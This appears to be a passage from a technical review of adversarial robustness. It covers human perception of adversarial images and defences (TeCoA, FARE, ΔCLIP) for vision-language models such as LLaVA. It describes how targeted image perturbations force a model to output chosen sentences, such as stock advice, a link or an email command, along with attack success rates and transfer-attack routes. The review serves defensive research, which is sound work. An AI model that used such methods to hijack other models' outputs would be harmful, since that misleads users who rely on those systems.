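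The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200. They then chose one of nine buttons, with no time limit. The table shows the results at an ℓ2 budget of 30. The figures for random noise come from the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

| Change to the photograph | Effect on people's answers |
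|---|---|
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong, compared with 11.6% on unaltered photographs |
| Untargeted attack, model trained at 3 | About 90% no longer named the original category |
| Targeted attack, models trained at 3 and 10 | 60% named the target (about 11% by guessing) |
| Targeted attack, ordinary model | No effect towards the target |
| Blending in a real photograph of the target category | No effect towards the target |

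All five kinds of perturbation had the same maximum size, so size can't explain why only some of them worked. People changed their answers when the perturbations followed the gradients of a sufficiently robust model. Perturbations from the model trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective, and those from the model trained at 10 had to be somewhat larger than those from the model trained at 3. This agrees with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients are most natural at an intermediate level of robustness, although three models are too few to locate the peak.

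A budget of 30 is large for adversarial training, ten times the training budget of the most effective model. The pictures have 150,528 pixel values, so an attack that spreads the change evenly can move each one by 30/√150,528, or about 20/255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per pixel value allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6. But 30 is small compared with the median distance between two natural images, which was about 132. The result therefore shows that a fairly small edit can change what people report, but not that attacks within the budgets used to train robust models usually do so.

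In a follow-up at a budget of 20, untargeted attacks worked about as well when people looked for 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't seem to explain the effect. The limited set of answers may have contributed more. People had to pick one of nine animals, so someone who saw a dog with a froglike back might have pressed "frog" without believing it was a frog. When the attacks started from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories often looked unconvincing. The 60% figure shows that the perturbations pushed answers in the intended direction, but some of those answers were probably guesses from a few features.

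People were also harder to mislead than a second robust ResNet-50, trained separately from the one that guided the attack. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to produce the same error rate in people. Most of the models in the earlier sections were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Perturbations made with such models were significantly less effective at pushing people towards a chosen category than those made with models trained against ℓ2 attacks.

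### Small nudges from subtle changes

Even tiny perturbations affect people's choices when the test is more sensitive. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two altered copies of the same photograph, for example one that networks would classify as a cat and one they would classify as a truck. They showed people both copies, with no time limit, and asked which was more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck.

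The 389 participants chose the copy that matched the question 52% of the time when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. A network that was not used to make the images chose the matching copy 85.3% of the time. The human effect is only two points above chance, but it is statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. People's choices from the same pair also depended on the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted copy.

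These perturbations barely affect what people say they see. Even at 16/255, participants made few errors when classifying a single altered image. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people typically felt they were choosing at random. When people choose the more cat-like of two pictures and neither looks like a cat, a faint signal can affect their choice, but it is too weak to make them mistake an obvious vase of flowers for something else. The result is therefore compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from ordinary models had no targeted effect, since their participants had to name a category and nearly always named the original object.

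Researchers had already disputed how to interpret such agreement. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict which labels networks would give to adversarial images, including collages and patterns like television static. In response, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argued that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It attributed the agreement that did exist to people making educated guesses from features such as colour and a short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

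Comparing two copies of the same photograph avoids part of this problem, because both contain the same objects and have similar colours. But people may still be responding to a few simple cues. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, and that a network built on self-attention (the mechanism in transformers) produced more of these than a convolutional one. People and networks may therefore be sensitive to the same fairly basic visual structure without necessarily sharing an idea of what a cat is.

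### When the attack changes the content

Gaziv and colleagues used a much larger budget than the model was trained for, but an attack can also change what people see within the standard budget. Bartoldson and colleagues had suspected this because their scaling laws levelled off at about 90% robust accuracy. They collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

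An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. One confident rating was enough because confident raters were usually right, whereas raters who weren't confident often got the label right by luck. By this rule, 727 of the images, or about 28%, were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images (roughly 284), most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. In one example, an image of a horse had changed to look like a dog. In the other invalid images, people couldn't clearly make out any object.

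The model's answers on the deceptive images are arguably correct. If a targeted attack changes a picture of a horse into one that people call a dog, it has changed the picture's content. A classifier should not be marked wrong for answering "dog", and the answer "horse" would contradict what people see. Better training therefore cannot correct every targeted success.

The raters could still recognise the original class in 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the model, and they shared the model's mistake in only about 11%. Counting these deceptive images as correct would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 76.5%. Leaving out all the invalid images would raise it to 79.49%, about 17 points below the 96.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the average person would score on the remaining images.

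These numbers are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, so they knew the purpose of the study and were familiar with CIFAR-10. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so a few of the invalid images were probably unclear before the attack. The estimates of human performance rest on the untested assumption that people would correctly label every image that the model had labelled correctly.

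The correction can also only raise the model's score, because raters saw only images that had fooled the model. Other changes within the budget might alter what people see but not the model's answer, as with the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited. A fair test would count such cases against the model.

Training attacks can also produce invalid images. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied a ten-step training attack to the same horse, the result looked like either a horse or a dog, but the training label was still "horse". They suggest removing such images from training too. This single example doesn't show how common such images are, but it fits the earlier explanation that robust overfitting is memorising labels that are too certain.

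Some attackers can also succeed by changing the content of an image. If someone alters the image of a speed-limit sign so that the number looks different, a car may drive at the wrong speed even though its classifier read the altered number correctly. A person watching the camera feed would read the same wrong number, so human supervision wouldn't help. Invalid images are a reason to correct classifiers' scores, but a system that relies on a classifier still needs other protection, such as a map of speed limits.

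### Do robust models classify images as people do?

Robust models evidently share some visual features with people, so they might also draw class boundaries in similar places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make robust models disagree.

The experiment used four leading ImageNet models adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255: two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of models and each pair of classes, such as "lion" and "race car", a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one model confidently chose the first class and the other confidently chose the second. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people viewed 168 images each and chose between the two classes at their own pace, so ten people judged each image.

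| What predicts a person's choice | Share of choices it matches |
|---|---|
| The four models, on images built to divide them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same models, on images built to divide the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

People largely agreed about the images, so the images weren't meaningless. Even on the images that all ten people classified the same way, the four models matched their choices only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The models did no better when participants said they were certain.

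The design forces the average of the table's first row to be 50%. On every image, one of the two models chose the first class and the other chose the second, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. But the design didn't force all four models to score so close to 50%. If one of them had classified images as people do, it would have matched people's choices far more often, and the models paired with it would have matched them far less. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed each model in turn. The model that the simulated people followed scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

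The results for the 17 other models are easier to interpret because nobody used those models to make or select the images. They predicted people's choices clearly better than chance, so robust models and people have something in common. But each model predicted individual choices less well than the majority of other people did. The models also did 14 points worse than another person, so ordinary variation between people can't account for the difference.

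These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because people can respond to the features a robust model uses to recognise a frog and still weigh them differently against the rest of the image. The two groups also searched for different kinds of images. Gaziv and colleagues changed images to push one model's classification towards a category, which tends to add features that many models and people recognise, whereas Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which two models disagreed, which brings out the peculiarities of each.

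Adversarial training at 4/255 trains a model to keep the same answer within that distance of ordinary photographs. The generated images could be farther than that from any photograph, so the four models' results on them don't amount to a failure at what they were trained to do. At those distances, the training objective gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between classes should be. People also judge such images without guidance, yet they mostly agree with one another.

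Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy showed no clear tendency to match people's choices more often. The sample is small, and all the models had the same type of robustness, so a link could exist in other models. But a high ranking on RobustBench isn't evidence that a model will classify unfamiliar images the way people do, even if its perturbations look meaningful to people.

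## Does adversarial training stop targeted attacks on vision-language models?

In most published tests, a model with an adversarially trained image encoder resists nearly all attacks that try to make it output one exact sentence, if the perturbation is no larger than those used in training. Attackers can still make the model describe a picture wrongly. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data resist both kinds of attack better than the fine-tuned encoders of 2024, and they lose less performance on clean images.

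### How a perturbation can produce a chosen sentence

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. Many such models get their image encoder from CLIP. CLIP's image encoder φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder ψ does the same for a phrase. Training places the embeddings of matching pictures and phrases close together. CLIP can therefore classify images "zero-shot", meaning without training on those classes. It picks the phrase, such as "A photo of a cat", whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's.

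LLaVA, the main test case in this research, feeds CLIP's image features through a small projection network into a language model, which writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To force a sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ, an attacker minimises

−[ln P(t₁ | x + δ) + ln P(t₂ | t₁, x + δ) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, x + δ)]

within the usual ℓ∞ budget. The prompt stays fixed. A single perturbation has to make each token in turn the most likely one, which is a stricter demand than raising the score of one class.

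Targeted attacks can succeed against a vision-language model with an ordinary encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA with six target sentences, including advice to sell stocks, a web link and a command to send an email. They used 25 images per sentence and 10,000 attack steps, and counted a success only if the output contained the exact sentence. All 150 attacks succeeded at 2/255, a change the researchers consider completely imperceptible. With only 500 steps, the success rate was 59.3%, so a short attack would have made the undefended model look partly robust.

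### TeCoA and FARE

The cheapest defence fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder and puts it back into LLaVA, leaving the projection and the language model unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs on ImageNet, at about 0.2% of the computing cost of training CLIP. They compared two losses. Mao and colleagues had introduced the first, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. The second is their own FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). Writing s(x, k) for the cosine similarity between φ(x) and the phrase for class k, and φ₀ for the original encoder, the losses for one image are:

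TeCoA: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −ln( e^s(x + δ, y) / the sum over classes k of e^s(x + δ, k) )

FARE: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP as the classifier. It needs labels, and its loss uses only the 1,000 ImageNet phrases, so training can distort how the encoder represents anything else. The loss also depends on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. If fine-tuning moved an image's embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), TeCoA's loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's language model would receive different numbers from those it was trained on. FARE's loss would be at least 25, the squared distance between the two embeddings.

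FARE uses no labels or phrases. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moves an image's embedding by a distance d, the embedding's cosine similarity with any phrase changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's original length. For example, if the original length is 10 and d is 1, the similarity changes by at most 0.2, whether or not the phrase names an ImageNet class.

On clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack, the distance was 81.9 for FARE and 335.0 for TeCoA, compared with 903.8 for the original encoder.

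### How FARE differs from TRADES

FARE's loss resembles the stability term in TRADES. Neither uses labels, and both pull the attacked output towards a clean output, even when that clean output is wrong. A low FARE loss also implies stability in the TRADES sense. If the new encoder's embedding stays within d of φ₀(x) under every permitted change to x, the embedding of the unchanged image is also within d of φ₀(x), so the new encoder's clean and attacked embeddings are at most 2d apart.

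TRADES and FARE differ mainly in their targets. In TRADES, both outputs come from the network being trained, so only the accuracy term stops it from producing the same output for every image. FARE's target comes from a frozen copy of CLIP, so an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a large loss, and FARE needs no separate accuracy term. AR-AT also treats the clean features as a fixed target, but they still change as the network learns.

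FARE therefore has no λ to adjust, and Schlarmann and colleagues control the trade-off through the training budget instead. FARE also has no term that could correct CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP embeds a photograph of a dog close to "cat", FARE trains the new encoder to keep it there under attack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT as combining an adversarial task loss with a term that matches the original model's predictions, which makes it closer to TRADES in form.

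### What fine-tuning gained and lost in 2024

At 2/255, no targeted attack succeeded against any of the four fine-tuned encoders. The table shows the results at 4/255. The last four columns give clean performance followed by performance under untargeted attacks. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages.

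| Encoder (training budget) | Targeted success | Captioning, COCO | Questions, VQAv2 | Questions about text in images, TextVQA | Zero-shot classification, 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 3.3% | 98.4 / 30.3 | 66.9 / 21.8 | 24.1 / 8.8 | 60.0 / 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 2.0% | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 67.0 / 20.5 |
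| TeCoA (4/255) | 0% | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 54.2 / 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 0% | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 61.1 / 32.4 |

The gap between targeted and untargeted success is much wider than in CIFAR-10 classifiers. With FARE trained at 4/255, no attacker got the chosen sentence, but untargeted attacks cut the captioning score by 60%. There are vastly more possible sentences than classes, so an attacker may be able to reach a great many wrong captions and still have almost no chance of reaching one picked in advance. A targeted success rate of 0% is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers can be trusted under attack. (Zero successes in 150 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.)

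At the same training budget, FARE loses less clean performance than TeCoA on all four measures. The exception is ImageNet itself, where TeCoA trained at 2/255 scores 80.2%, above the original CLIP's 74.9%, because it learned from ImageNet labels. Its average accuracy on the other 13 datasets fell by 13 points, a loss that would be missed if ImageNet results alone were used to suggest that adversarial training improved clean accuracy.

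FARE doesn't use labels, but its performance still depends on its training images. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, FARE trained at 4/255 reduces clean accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, below TeCoA's 22.5%. The proof about cosine similarities helps only where the embedding stays close to the original, and training on ImageNet photographs gives little assurance that it will for satellite images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most of its tests on natural image variation.

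### Training the encoder at web scale

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training throughout the image encoder's pre-training, because fine-tuning on ImageNet limits what the encoder can learn about robustness. At each step, the attack perturbs images to make them match the wrong captions. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, processed about 5.8 billion training samples. They then trained LLaVA on attacked images too, to teach it to predict the right words despite the perturbation.

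The table gives success rates for a repeat of the targeted attacks with the same six sentences, ten images per sentence and 5,000 steps. The TeCoA and FARE models had been trained with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA also trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
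| ΔCLIP, LLaVA also trained at 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

TeCoA's advantage over FARE at 16/255 may not be a strength. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to answer without much regard to the image, and a model that ignored images completely would be useless despite a targeted success rate of zero. Even where the attacks at 8/255 failed to produce the target sentence, the captions had CIDEr scores of 54.5 for TeCoA and 57.9 for FARE, compared with 103.5 for LLaVA with ΔCLIP and no further adversarial training.

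LLaVA performed almost as well on clean images with ΔCLIP as with an ordinary CLIP encoder that takes images of the same size, scoring 75.9% versus 76.6% on VQAv2 and 45.1% versus 46.1% on TextVQA. But ΔCLIP is a larger network, so the comparison probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared encoders of the same size. They trained LLaVA's other parts to work with the web-scale encoder in this table, which had already been adversarially trained on image-text pairs. The scores are averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, and the attacks are untargeted.

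| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Part of the gain could come from retraining the language model, which FARE is designed to avoid. But retraining alone isn't enough. When Malik and colleagues retrained the language model with a smaller encoder, adversarially trained only on ImageNet, the captioning score under attack was 7.3, lower than FARE's.

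### How well does FARE hold up beyond its training budget?

Published results differ on how often targeted attacks succeed against FARE at 8/255, twice its training budget. Wang and colleagues succeeded once in 60 attempts. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) used three sentences and 10,000 steps and succeeded in 12% of attempts. In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for images 336 pixels on a side instead of 224. They describe the attacks at 8/255 as "largely successful" and its resistance at lower budgets as partial.

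The larger images give an attacker 2.25 times as many pixel values to change, which could account for some of the difference. The sentences, photographs and numbers of steps also varied, and nobody has tested these factors separately. It is safest to assume that FARE's perfect score in 2024 applies only to that version of the encoder within its training budget. Web-scale encoders have resisted attacks better at 8/255. In *Robust-LLaVA*, none of the 75 attacks succeeded against a model built on one of the giant ImageNet transformers that Wang and Li had trained, and in the 2026 study the models with web-scale encoders also suppressed the attacks.

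### Why the encoder has to be robust first

Adversarially training only the parts of the model outside the image encoder doesn't work. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder fixed and trained LLaVA's other parts on attacked images, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attack was still zero. Wang and colleagues also ended up with a useless model in their attempt with ordinary CLIP. This is probably because an attack on a fragile encoder can replace most of the information about the image before the language model receives it.

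Adding an ordinary encoder alongside a robust one makes the model vulnerable again. In *Robust-LLaVA*, under attack at 4/255, the captioning score was 93.2 with a robust encoder alone and 18.1 when the language model also received features from ordinary CLIP. MixedNUTS avoids this problem by capping the non-robust classifier's share of the final probabilities, but LLaVA has no comparable limit on how much its language model relies on the CLIP features.

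### Which findings from classifiers carry over?

Larger perturbations defeat models that resist smaller ones, more training data improves both clean and robust performance, and testing with weak attacks overstates robustness. For example, in the 2026 tests with perturbations of 8/255, FARE's captioning score on COCO was 48.6 under a single attack and 17.9 under a stronger series of attacks. In their "untargeted" tests on question answering, Schlarmann and colleagues also include targeted attacks that aim for the answers "Maybe" and "Word", as AutoAttack includes targeted attacks for classifiers.

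Wang and colleagues noticed that when attacks on their most robust models used perturbations of up to 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the image. If the words are legible, a model that repeats them has read the altered image correctly, like the classifier that answered "dog" for the altered horse. They saw this in a few example images and didn't test whether people could read the words.

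Almost no experiments have tested whether similar targets are easier to reach, as they are in classifiers. The equivalent of turning a cat into a dog would be changing "a red traffic light" to "a green traffic light", which leaves most of the sentence unchanged. Most target sentences in the 2024 and 2025 experiments are unrelated to the photographs. The nearest exception is a sentence about side effects of vaccination, which Schlarmann and colleagues paired with pictures of patients and syringes. The attack never succeeded against a fine-tuned encoder at up to 4/255, but it still had to produce a whole new sentence.

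The evidence on transfer attacks is also open to doubt. Schlarmann and colleagues used ordinary encoders to make images to fool OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model. These images cut the captioning score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to 25.5, while LLaVA with FARE still scored 108.8. But targeted attacks on classifiers were much more effective when made with robust substitutes, and anyone can now download robust versions of CLIP to use as substitutes.
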